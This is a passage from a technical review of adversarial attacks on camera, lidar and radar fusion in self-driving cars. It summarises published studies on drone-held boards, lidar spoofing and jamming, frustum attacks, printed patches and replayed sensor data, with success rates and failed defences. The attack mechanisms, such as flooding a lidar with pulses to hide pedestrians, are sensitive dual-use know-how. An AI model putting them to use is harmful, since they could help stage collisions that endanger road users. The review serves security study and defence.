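In the drone test, at least one sensor detected the car in 10% of the frames with boards, so the attack succeeded in 90% even against an "either" rule. A majority vote among the three sensors would have done worse. The radar never detected the car, so a majority would have needed both the camera and the lidar, and the figures imply that both detected it in only about 1% of frames (7% + 4% − 10%).

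No sensor detected the car from more than 15 m away. At least one sensor detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 m, and in 24% between 10 and 5 m. Zhu and colleagues note that a vehicle can need more than 10 m to stop.

They then fed the detections into the planning software of Baidu Apollo. Apollo stopped 8 m short of the target car without the boards, but collided with it in both scenes when the boards were present. A few late detections may not prevent a collision, because Apollo's tracking software accepts an object only after several detections within a short time. That rule filters out false alarms, but it can also discard a real car that the sensors detect only occasionally. The collisions occurred in software, so they don't show what a complete vehicle would have done.

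The result changed little when the Lincoln approached from the left or right, when another vehicle passed, or when its speed varied between 5 and 20 mph. In all these tests, the sensors together detected the car in 7% to 12% of frames. The frames come from repeated drives in very few scenes, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

### Whether a third sensor made the attack harder

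Zhu and colleagues also attacked six learned fusion systems on the KITTI scenes, designing the boards separately for each system and minimising its final confidence score instead of the sum of three scores. All six systems had detected every target car before the attack. The table also includes their decision-level system for comparison.

| System | Type of fusion | Sensors | Detection rate under attack | Average number of boards |
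|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate detectors | Decision-level | Camera, lidar, radar | 6% | 2.41 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | Camera, lidar | 8% | 2.21 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | Camera, radar | 4% | 2.65 |
| Radarnet | Feature-level | Lidar, radar | 2% | 2.35 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | Camera, radar | 0% | 2.77 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Camera, radar | 0% | 2.58 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | Camera, lidar, radar | 10% | 2.62 |

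The two systems with three sensors detected the car in 6% and 10% of cases, compared with 0% to 8% for those with two. The attacker didn't need noticeably more boards against three sensors either. This is only a rough comparison, because the systems also differ in many other ways. A better test would attack the same system with and without its radar. The paper doesn't do this, but it does estimate how heavily each system relies on each sensor.

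Radar made the attack harder to invent. The roof object never succeeded against all three sensors, and the attackers had to find a different physical effect to overcome the radar. Once they had, radar gave no further protection in the testbed, where it missed the car in every frame with boards.

That result may depend on the type of radar software. The testbed used a conventional threshold, while *TileMask* targeted neural networks that detect objects in radar data. It used differently built metal objects and reported a 93% success rate. The 2023 paper describes neural radar detectors as widely used in autonomous driving, but the 2024 paper, which shares most of its authors, says that the radar part of existing fusion systems doesn't rely on deep learning. So it is unclear how many vehicles have the kind of radar that the foil defeated on the road.

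*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* gives another reason to doubt that adding radar is enough. It tested five camera-radar models on recorded data, using eight ways of disturbing the camera and three of disturbing the radar. Disturbing the camera alone severely reduced the models' performance, partly because they relied heavily on camera features. The study disturbed one sensor at a time and left joint attacks to later work.

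### How practical the attack is

The boards are cheap, but designing them requires white-box knowledge of the whole fusion system. Zhu and colleagues still describe the attack as cheap and easy to carry out, and they defend the assumption that an attacker would have this knowledge on much the same grounds as Cao and colleagues did. The attacker can use data from a simulator or similar sensors instead of the victim's own.

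The research group was more cautious in a university news article, *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars* (Kaiser, 2024). The researchers said that members of the public were unlikely to obtain full knowledge of a vehicle's radar detection system, and that their work did not mean existing automated vehicles were unsafe. The 2024 paper includes no test of how well boards designed for one fusion system would work against another.

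The attacker also chooses the road, the weather and the target car, then designs boards for that scene. This setup is realistic for someone staging a single crash to commit insurance fraud or damage a company's reputation. We can infer much less from it about the danger from a board left beside an arbitrary road.

Drones have to hold the boards in place throughout the approach. Zhu and colleagues put this at 2.8 seconds, the time needed to cover their 25 m test distance at 20 mph. At 5 mph it would take about 11 seconds. The attack tolerated placement errors somewhat larger than those of the hobby drones they used, but they report no tests in strong wind. They argue that onlookers might take the drones for deliveries or hobby flying, but they did not test this on people, whereas Cao and colleagues did for their cone. Attaching the boards to the target car avoids the need for hovering, but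 the attacker then needs access to that car.

The age of the testbed's lidar also limits what the results show about newer vehicles. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) classes it as a first-generation model from 2017 and says that newer units produce denser point clouds. A denser cloud would leave more points on the target car, but it is unknown whether that would be enough to reveal the car.

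Later work has added little evidence about attacks on all three sensors. Zhu and colleagues presented their attack again as a poster at the NDSS security conference, with no new experiments. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which seven attacked sensor fusion and only the one by Zhu and colleagues covered camera, lidar and radar together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another review, cites a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues for an attack on all three sensors using a single object. This may be a separate study or a mistaken reference to the one by Zhu and colleagues. No independent team appears to have repeated the road tests.

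## Spoofed signals that keep camera and lidar in agreement

An attacker can also spoof a vehicle's sensors, most often by aiming laser pulses at the lidar, without putting an altered object near the road. Fusion tends to reject false lidar points that match nothing in the camera image, so the attacker can place them in line with a real object that the camera detects, or try to spoof the camera as well.

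### How a false pulse becomes a point

A lidar calculates the distance to a reflecting point from the pulse's round-trip time *t* and the speed of light *c*, about 30 cm per nanosecond:

*d* = *ct*/2

A lidar pulse that hits a car 30 m away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the lidar after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 15 m instead, in whatever direction it was measuring at the time. To draw a chosen shape in the point cloud, the attacker therefore has to know when the lidar will send each pulse and in which direction.

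*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the first lidar spoofing attack to 2015, when researchers relayed a lidar's own pulses back to it. The relay could only delay the pulses, so the false object never appeared closer than the attacker's device. It also always appeared in the device's direction. Later attackers used the lidar's known scanning pattern to predict its next pulses, which let them send false pulses early enough to make an object appear closer than their device.

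Newer lidars randomise the time between pulses, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict the next one. If a lidar shifted each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, false points meant for one distance would scatter over 15 m.

Some newer lidars also code their pulses, which researchers call pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that two commercial lidars send their pulses in pairs with varying gaps. The lidars apparently accept a return only if the gap matches. Manufacturers introduced randomised timing and coded pulses to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. A more complex code would be harder to imitate, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or shorten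 the lidar's range.

Hiding an object requires less precision than creating one. An attacker can flood the lidar with rapid pulses, which replace the true returns with points at random distances. The attacker can do this without knowing the lidar's timing, and some pulses may match its code by chance. The detector then finds no cluster of points shaped like a car or a pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the flooded point cloud as nearly random noise with too little structure left to recover the scene, which helps explain why software struggles to repair the damage.

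### What researchers have shown on hardware

Most early experiments used one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In their 2023 paper, Sato and colleagues tested nine models. They injected more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, in recognisable shapes such as a car and a person, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But the VLP-16 was the only model tested on which an attacker could feasibly inject a chosen pattern. Newer models were still vulnerable to hiding attacks. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, the team concealed five real cars from them.

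It is less clear how well randomised timing protects against phantoms. The 2023 paper warns that it may help less than researchers had expected, but the 2025 study, which shares several authors with it, calls randomised timing an effective defence against attacks that rely on predicting the pulses.

Before 2025, nobody had shown lidar spoofing against a vehicle travelling faster than about 5 km/h. In the 2025 study, a roadside spoofer automatically aimed at a lidar on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 m away. The road was straight and flat, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane. With one newer lidar, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 20 and 30 m.

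The team also adapted the attack for a lidar with coded pulses. At 60 km/h, the adapted attack hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 m, but in only half the frames between 20 and 30 m. The shorter-range result is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian in just 49% of frames at that range even without an attack.

Sato and colleagues tested the phantom attack on an older lidar with a fixed scanning pattern. With the car moving at 60 km/h, they created a false wall that averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from it.

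In slower tests, researchers attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI. The vehicle stopped for a false wall while driving at 15 km/h. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable mock car that it had stopped for when there was no attack.

The vehicle detected objects with lidar alone, so these tests don't show whether a camera would have prevented the collision. Flooding the lidar leaves the camera image unchanged, so a rule that accepts a detection from either sensor would still report an object that the camera detects. The 2025 study, which did not test a fused system, argues that fusion is far from a sufficient defence, partly because current driverless vehicles rely heavily on lidar.

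### False points in line with a real car

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues introduced, gets past fusion by spoofing only the lidar. It exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. If the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* has a width in the image of

*w* = *fW*/*Z*

If *f* is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away is 90 pixels wide in the image. An object 0.9 m wide at 10 m would also be 90 pixels wide, as would one 2.7 m wide at 30 m. All three fit in the same frustum, the widening wedge of space that the camera's rectangle marks out.

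The attacker places false lidar points in this frustum, behind or in front of the real car. The fusion software projects these points onto the car's pixels in the image, so the camera data appear to support an object at the wrong distance.

In this attack, unlike those with cones and boards, the camera's detector correctly detects a car in that direction. Only the lidar's distance is wrong, and the camera provides no independent distance measurement to correct it. In Mobileye's terms, the sensors are complementary in this respect rather than redundant.

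The image does contain a rough clue. A normal car at 30 m should be 60 pixels wide, not 90. But a decision-level system that only checks for overlap might still accept the match. If the smaller rectangle lies at the centre of the larger one and has the same proportions, it covers

(60/90)² ≈ 44%

of the larger one's area. Whether this counts as a match depends on the threshold that the engineers chose.

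In cascaded fusion, the lidar part of the network looks for an object in the frustum defined by the camera's rectangle, which also contains the false points. Frustum PointNet produces one box for each rectangle, so if it places that box on the false cluster, it no longer reports the car at its true position. In one example, 20 false points caused this error even though the real car had 238 points. Hallyburton and colleagues call the error a translation because the car seems to have moved. It creates a phantom car and hides the real one. In feature-level fusion, the false points can also become associated with image features of the real car.

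Hallyburton and colleagues found that the shadow region directly behind a car is especially vulnerable to spoofed points. Points there should look suspicious, since the car blocks laser pulses from reaching that area. The networks may not have learned that one object can hide another, but the researchers left the explanation to later work.

The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the detector. The points don't have to form a particular shape, since randomly scattered points worked about as well as the outline of a car. This makes the attack more practical, because attackers can inject a chosen pattern into only a few lidars. The points must still appear at about the right distance and in the right direction, so an unpredictable lidar remains an obstacle.

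### Eight algorithms and the defences that failed

Hallyburton and colleagues studied three lidar-only detectors and five systems that combine lidar with a camera. They also tested CARLO, a defence that rejects a detected object if many laser pulses appear to have passed through it. The table's last column gives the share of successful attacks that still worked with CARLO in place.

| System | Sensors | Type of fusion | Still successful with CARLO |
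|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | None | 100% |
| PointRCNN | Lidar | None | 99.9% |
| PIXOR | Lidar | None | 92.3% |
| Frustum ConvNet | Camera, lidar | Cascaded | 100% |
| Frustum PointNet | Camera, lidar | Cascaded | 99.8% |
| AVOD | Camera, lidar | Feature-level | 100% |
| EPNet | Camera, lidar | Feature-level | 99.9% |
| Baidu Apollo | Camera, lidar | Decision-level | Not tested |

For every system except Apollo, the team simulated the attack on recorded KITTI scenes, in more than 75 million variations. They varied the number of false points and how far those points were from each real car, and counted a car as attackable if at least one combination worked. When the car was 15 to 40 m away, attackers could create a phantom in nearly 100% of cases for all seven systems. At 35 m, they could also hide about half of the real cars from every system except EPNet.

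These rates count an attack as successful if any one of many combinations worked, unlike ordinary attack success rates. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can't tell in advance which combination will work. Hallyburton and colleagues suspect that one choice of settings would fool many systems, but they left a direct test to later work.

For the same reason, one can't directly compare these figures with the results for attacks that added false points without accounting for the camera. Those attacks mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time against Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD. EPNet was easier to fool, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

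CARLO failed because the false object in the tests was behind a real car, which blocked the pulses that would otherwise have passed through the false object and shown that nothing was there.

CARLO also gave attackers a new way to hide real objects. They could place false points behind a real car so that laser pulses seemed to have passed through it, which made CARLO reject the car. At 50 m, this worked in about 40% of cases. The defence has the same trade-off as the "both" rule.

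Hallyburton and colleagues tested two other defences. One, called SVF, gives the detector an extra score for each point, based on how the scene looks from the front. About 90% of attacks still succeeded against a version of PointPillars with SVF added. The other, Shadow-Catcher, checks whether the space behind a detected object looks like a real shadow. Between 58% and 91% of attacks on the four camera-lidar systems still succeeded, and the defence wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. The team rebuilt all three defences because the original code wasn't available, so their versions may differ from the intended designs.

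They did not run LIFE, a defence that compares camera and lidar data, but argued that it would also fail because the false points appear in the right part of the image.

### From false detections to a false track

Tracking software tends to ignore isolated detections and rejects implausible jumps, so the attacker has to keep up the deception and move the false points gradually.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated a vehicle waiting at an intersection with a stationary car 35 m away. Over two seconds, they added ten clusters of false points behind that car, each closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted that a vehicle would hit the waiting one in just over a second. In a motorway example, five false detections over one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up, although the real car had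 not changed speed.

They also tested the attack on Baidu Apollo, using camera and lidar data recorded in a simulator. After they added false points in front of a real car, Apollo detected a nearby object and braked hard. They had also wanted to test points behind the car, but Apollo could barely evade an oncoming vehicle even with correct data.

The evidence from physical equipment is more limited. Using a VLP-16 lidar and a spoofer placed behind the target car, the team moved a cluster of false points closer to the car and farther away. They repeated this while the target car was moving, but the spoofer and the attacked lidar stayed still. These experiments show that an attacker can control where the points appear, but not that the attack works against a moving vehicle with a working camera-lidar system.

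### Matching phantoms for both sensors

The frustum attack needs a real object for the camera to detect. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose spoofing both sensors to fake an object where none exists. An infrared projector would make the camera detect a car or pedestrian, while a second device would create lidar points at the same place. If both detectors accepted the phantom, the vehicle would report it even under a rule that requires them to agree.

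Khan and Hasan edited recorded data from 400 KITTI scenes and used no spoofing hardware. They pasted a picture of the object into the camera image and added a cluster of points to the lidar data. They counted an attack as successful when the detector reported the right type of object near the intended place, with a confidence score above 0.5.

| Phantom | Scenes | Detected | Success rate | Average confidence when detected |
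|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both types | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan describe the confidence scores as alarmingly high, but the average for pedestrians was only slightly above the threshold and excluded detections below it.

A more serious problem is that the camera may have contributed nothing to these results. The detector was PointPillars, which its developers published as a lidar-only network. Khan and colleagues themselves discuss it under lidar perception in their review. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes an early-fusion pipeline that attaches image features to each lidar point before passing the points to PointPillars. But elsewhere the paper refers only to a pre-trained PointPillars model, and it doesn't say which image network supplied the features or whether anyone retrained PointPillars to use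 them.

Khan and Hasan report no ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes). Running the same 400 scenes with only the false lidar points, with only the false image, and with the two in different places could have shown whether the attack depended on the two signals agreeing. If the lidar points alone had produced about 342 detections, the false image would have been irrelevant.

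The team took the false objects from other KITTI scenes, so a lidar-only detector would probably recognise many of them too. In one example, the paper's caption attributes the phantom pedestrian to the added point cloud. The 85.5% figure therefore shows that the detector accepted convincing lidar points, but it may show nothing about fusion.

The idea is still sound, but Khan and Hasan haven't shown that an attacker could produce such a phantom on a road, or that matching camera data made their phantom more convincing.

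### Tape over a sensor

Laskov (2026) describes a more recent attack in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Researchers from Munich presented it in August 2026 under the title *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. The attacker alters what a vehicle's lidar or camera receives by sticking a particular kind of tape over it. This requires physical contact, but both sensors are on the outside of the car, and owners may not often check them.

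Laskov says the attack can target either sensor, but doesn't mention testing it on fused perception or with both sensors covered at once. If tape made objects appear in the wrong direction for the camera alone, the lidar would still place them correctly, and the fusion step could detect the mismatch. To keep the sensors in agreement, the attacker would need two pieces of tape that shifted both views by matching amounts. It is unclear whether the researchers tried this.

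Tape moves with the vehicle, so the attacker wouldn't have to aim it as they would a laser or projector.

### Matching two signals compared with placing one object

Aiming and timing are the main difficulties for an attacker who spoofs two sensors. Khan and Hasan's attacker would need a clear view of both sensors and an estimate of how they are mounted relative to each other. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 m away spans about one degree of the camera's view, so if the projector's aim were off by one degree, the false image and the false lidar points would no longer overlap.

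The two signals must also arrive close enough in time for the fusion step to combine them. The lidar used for KITTI takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan. In that time, a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m. The attacker would have to keep adjusting both signals as the car approached, and strong sunlight could weaken the infrared image.

An attacker who uses a misshapen cone or a set of boards does not need to match two signals, because both sensors record the same object. Such objects are hard to design, since the successful searches relied on white-box knowledge of the detectors. A spoofer can instead imitate an ordinary car or pedestrian, which the detectors already recognise.

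In the frustum attack, a real car supplies a correct camera image, so the attacker only has to spoof the lidar and doesn't need to know the detector. The 2025 experiments show that a spoofer can follow a lidar moving at 60 km/h, but their phantom attack used an older lidar and no camera. Hallyburton and colleagues tested fusion, but with simulated false points or stationary spoofing equipment. A convincing road test would have to follow a moving target vehicle and place false points in line with a real car while the target vehicle ran its own fusion software.

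## How learned fusion lets one sensor's error decide the result

In the frustum attack, the camera can't correct the lidar because the camera doesn't measure distance. In feature-level fusion, an attacker who corrupts one sensor's data can hide an object that the other sensor recorded correctly. The network combines numbers from both sensors before it detects objects, so a large enough error in one sensor's numbers can outweigh correct numbers from the other.

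### What happens when features mix

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two camera features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and three lidar features, *b*₁ to *b*₃. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of all five:

*c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*a*₂ + *w*ᵢ₃*b*₁ + *w*ᵢ₄*b*₂ + *w*ᵢ₅*b*₃

If an attacker changes *a*₁ by Δ and leaves everything else alone, each fused feature becomes

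*c*ᵢ′ = *c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ₁Δ

The error reaches every fused feature in which *a*₁ has any weight, even though the lidar features are still correct. The amount of damage depends on the weights.

A simplified example shows how learned fusion differs from a vote. Suppose the camera normally contributes 2 to an object's score, the lidar contributes 3, and the system reports the object if the total exceeds 2.5. If the camera fails and contributes 0, the lidar's 3 is still enough. But if an attacker can push the camera's contribution down to −1, the total falls to 2 and the system doesn't report the object. If the system instead reported any object that either sensor detected, a miss by the camera couldn't cancel the lidar's detection. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they usually have no built-in limit on how strongly one sensor can count against another.

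Switching a sensor off is therefore a poor test of what an attack on it could do. Cheng and colleagues report that an attack through the camera alone more than halved the mean average precision of BEVFusion-PKU, one of two models called BEVFusion, in one test scene. This score, averaged over types of object, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The model scored 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 with lidar alone, a difference too small to suggest such a weakness. Random noise was also a poor guide, because it did less harm to fused models when added to the images than when added to the point clouds.

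### A textured object on a car's roof

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, measured which sensor's features matter most to an attacker. They designed an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the car from detection, optimising its shape and colours together. They rendered the object into recorded images and point clouds rather than building it. The same object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues designed a new cone for each scene.

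The attackers had full knowledge of their target, a feature-level detector called MMF. The researchers used two datasets, KITTI and the larger XENITH, which comes from self-driving cars in North American cities. They optimised separate objects against the camera features, the lidar features and both, but both sensors recorded the object in every test.

| Detector | Object optimised against | Vehicles hidden, KITTI | Vehicles hidden, XENITH |
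|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 32% | 24% |
| Camera and lidar | Neither (random object) | 6% | 5% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 8% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 26% | 43% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 33% | 43% |

Most of the attack's effect came through the camera features. Adding a camera helped against an attacker who targeted only the lidar, cutting the share of hidden vehicles on KITTI from 32% to 8%. But an attacker who targeted both sensors succeeded about as often against the fused detector as against a lidar-only one on KITTI, and much more often on XENITH. The comparison is not exact, because the lidar-only figures come from an earlier attack by some of the same researchers.

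"Hidden" also covers some vehicles that the detector found but misplaced. Tu and colleagues counted a detection only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. For a car 4.5 m long, a box of the right size that is 80 cm too far forward just fails this test:

(4.5 − 0.8) / (4.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.698

An object made for one dataset's detector worked less well on the other's. The KITTI object hid 14% of XENITH vehicles, and the XENITH object hid 13% of KITTI vehicles. Both rates were well above those for random objects, so an attacker might not need the exact trained network.

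### How projection creates distant false objects

The roof object also made the detector report vehicles that weren't there, in 4% of cases on KITTI and 12% on XENITH. Some of these false vehicles were far from the car that carried the object.

An object on a car's roof can cause false detections far from the car because of how the software matches the two sensors. To combine camera and lidar features, the software projects each lidar point into the image and gives that point the image features it finds there. Each pixel represents a line of sight, so a pixel just above the roof may show a building 60 m away, and the lidar points from that building receive the features at that pixel. If the object has corrupted those features, the lidar points carry the corruption to the building's position, and the network may report a vehicle there.

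According to Tu and colleagues, the corruption spreads beyond the object's outline for two reasons. First, each image feature summarises a patch of pixels, so a feature just outside the outline still contains part of the object. Second, the sensors record at different times, because a camera captures its image almost at once while a rotating lidar collects points throughout each rotation. A vehicle turning at 20 degrees a second rotates by one degree in 50 milliseconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this shifts the view by about 17 pixels, and Tu and colleagues say that a few pixels are enough to match a lidar point with the wrong object.

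They then tried adversarial training, training the detector on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them, and kept improving the roof object as the detector improved. On XENITH, the share of hidden vehicles fell from 43% to 8%, and to 4% when they also added layers that smooth the image features. Average precision on ordinary data fell only slightly, from 84.6 to 84.0 on a scale of 100. Compressing the images to remove fine detail did not help.

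False objects were harder to remove. With the smoothing layers, the detector still reported them in 8% of cases, compared with 12% before. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the faulty matching of pixels to lidar points, which retraining doesn't correct. They also warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack absent from the training data.

### When the camera decides where the lidar looks

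In *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) call the image detector the bottleneck of cascaded fusion, because the lidar part searches only where that detector has found something. They put a digital object on car roofs in KITTI scenes and attacked both parts of Frustum PointNet. For cars of moderate difficulty, average precision fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

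Part of that fall may have had nothing to do with optimisation. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) also tried a plain grey sphere in a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*. The sphere lowered Frustum PointNet's precision from 91 to 53 for the easiest cars. They suggest that this was because the training data rarely included objects on car roofs. Frustum PointNet always places a box in each region proposed from the camera image, and it still found most cars when its boxes needed less overlap with the true ones to count as correct. The sphere therefore seems to have shifted many boxes without making the cars disappear.

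The follow-up also included an attack on EPNet, a feature-level model. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each model missed, using the same 70% overlap requirement.

| Object optimised against | Frustum PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (feature-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain sphere) | 24% | 5% |
| Lidar | 34% | 6% |
| Camera | 43% | 49% |
| Both | 56% | 63% |

For a cascade to find a car, both parts have to work, as under a "both" rule. If the camera and lidar attacks caused failures independently, the combined rate would be

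1 − (1 − 0.342)(1 − 0.428) ≈ 62%

which is not far from the 56% that the researchers measured. A second attack helps here mainly because it catches some of the cars that the first one missed. The single-sensor rows for Frustum PointNet are diagnostic, since the researchers put the object into only one sensor's data. A real object would appear in both.

Against EPNet, by contrast, the lidar attack alone was barely more effective than a plain sphere, yet adding it to the camera attack raised the success rate from 49% to 63%. A small lidar error may be harmless when the camera features are sound but still be enough to hide a car whose score the camera attack has already lowered. The object used against EPNet was also slightly larger than the one used against Frustum PointNet, so the two columns don't show which kind of fusion is safer.

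### Patches that act only on the camera

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, using flat printed patterns that change the image but not the lidar data. They tested six camera-lidar fusion models and BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. The attackers had white-box knowledge of the models.

They began by mapping which parts of an image an attacker could exploit. For each model, a search altered the whole image while adjusting a mask *M*, which sets how strongly each area may change, from 0 to 1. The search minimised

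mean(*s*²) + *λ* · mean(*M*²)

where *s* stands for the detection scores and *λ* sets the penalty for changing the image. The penalty pushes the mask towards zero wherever changes don't help to lower the scores, so the areas that stay bright are the sensitive ones.

Cheng and colleagues called a model object-sensitive if the mask was, on average, more than three times as strong on objects as on the background. Otherwise they called it globally sensitive. BEVFormer and four of the fused models were object-sensitive. The two BEVFusion models were globally sensitive, so a pattern on the road or a wall might affect them too.

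The researchers then tested a patch on the road, meant to hide everything nearby, and another on the back of a vehicle, meant to hide only that vehicle.

| Model | Sensors | Precision before and after road patch | Target's score before and after vehicle patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Camera, lidar | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | Camera, lidar | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
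| UVTR | Camera, lidar | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Camera, lidar | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Camera, lidar | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | Camera, lidar | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road patch degraded detection only in the two globally sensitive models. BEVFusion-PKU's precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the patch did not touch any pedestrians. The vehicle patch lowered the target's average score below 0.3, the threshold for a valid detection, in every model, but hardly changed the detection of other objects.

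The difference seems to come from the network that turns images into features. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. Most of the object-sensitive models use ResNet, whose filters each cover only a few pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. They therefore recommend ResNet, but using it would not stop a patch on the object itself.

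A model that is robust to one attack can still be vulnerable to another. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, a misshapen cone fooled DeepInteraction far more often than BEVFusion, while the road patch fooled BEVFusion more often.

Each type of patch was tested mainly in one recorded scene. The first half of the frames was used to design the patch and the second half to test it. The road patch could hide passers-by who appeared later, but the test doesn't show that it would work at another junction. Its effect had almost vanished at 10 m.

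In a physical test, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed three people near it. They replaced the front camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs and kept the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The camera pattern therefore still worked when printed, but the researchers did not scan the people or the road with lidar.

### Attacks through the lidar alone

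Lidar can be the weaker side. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) attacked MVX-Net, which attaches image features to lidar points. They added false lidar points above cars in the KITTI dataset and left the images unchanged. Of 100 cars, 20 false points hid 39, and 200 points hid 99.

The researchers simulated these points but restricted them to positions a spoofer might produce. Each laser beam could record only one point, at one of the lidar's fixed vertical angles, and all the points had to lie within a narrow horizontal range. The search required full knowledge of the model. Unlike the frustum attack, this attack needs a carefully chosen pattern of points, which would be difficult to inject into most newer lidars.

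In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on lidar without falsifying any measurements. Their attack, DejaVu, sends old data from one sensor with a new timestamp, so the fusion software combines, for example, a current image with an earlier lidar scan. Unlike attacks that use physical objects or false light signals, DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, perhaps through the diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or a component altered at the factory.

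Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced MVX-Net's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference, but the delayed images were still ordinary ones, so this doesn't show that MVX-Net would resist an image designed to mislead it.

Many of the failures behind the fall to 9.7 may have been boxes about a metre out of place rather than missed cars. One frame in KITTI lasts about a tenth of a second, in which a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers 83 cm. That is enough to shift the box around a parked car ahead below the 70% overlap that KITTI normally requires for cars. A misplaced box can still be dangerous, but it is a different failure from driving towards an undetected car.

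BEVFusion got more help from the camera. Its precision for cars was 88.8 without an attack, 82.2 with a delayed camera, 30.5 with a delayed lidar and 9.6 with both delayed, so the current image preserved some accuracy when only the lidar data were old. These scores were the same for delays of one frame and five, which is odd because older data should match the scene less well.

The camera mattered more for tracking objects over time. Shahriar and colleagues tested a model that detects and tracks cars, using a score that falls when the model misses cars, detects cars that aren't there or confuses one car with another. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the score from 82.1 to 22.1, while delaying the lidar by five frames only reduced it to 80.5. When both sensors were five frames late, the score was 80.9, because their data still matched. But a vehicle with both sensors delayed this way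 would be tracking traffic as it was half a second earlier, so agreement between the sensors would not make it safe.

### When one sensor is enough

Most of these experiments don't compare fused and single-sensor detectors under the same attacks. *Unity is Strength?* (2024), a benchmark for this comparison, covers seven fused and five single-sensor detectors, with five types of lidar attack and six types of camera attack. It is meant to show whether fusion improves robustness and how the fusion model's design affects it.

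The attack studies give mixed evidence on whether fusion protects against attacks. When Tu and colleagues optimised the roof object only against lidar, fusion made it much less effective. In the vehicle-patch test, fusion helped only slightly. The target's score fell by 90% in the camera-only model and by an average of 79% in the fused models, where it still ended up below the detection threshold.

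In the recent paper *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbing only the camera severely harmed fused models, while disturbing the radar did less damage. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show fusion outperforming the best single-sensor detector when the attacker can choose which sensor to target.

In the simplified sum from the start of this section, an attacker can hide an object through the camera alone if

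*C*ₘᵢₙ + *L* < *T*

where *C*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest contribution the attacker can force from the camera, *L* is the lidar's correct contribution and *T* is the detection threshold. Under an "either" rule, *C*ₘᵢₙ is zero and *L* is enough for a detection by itself, so the attacker needs a joint attack. In a cascade that starts with the camera, fooling the camera removes *L* as well.

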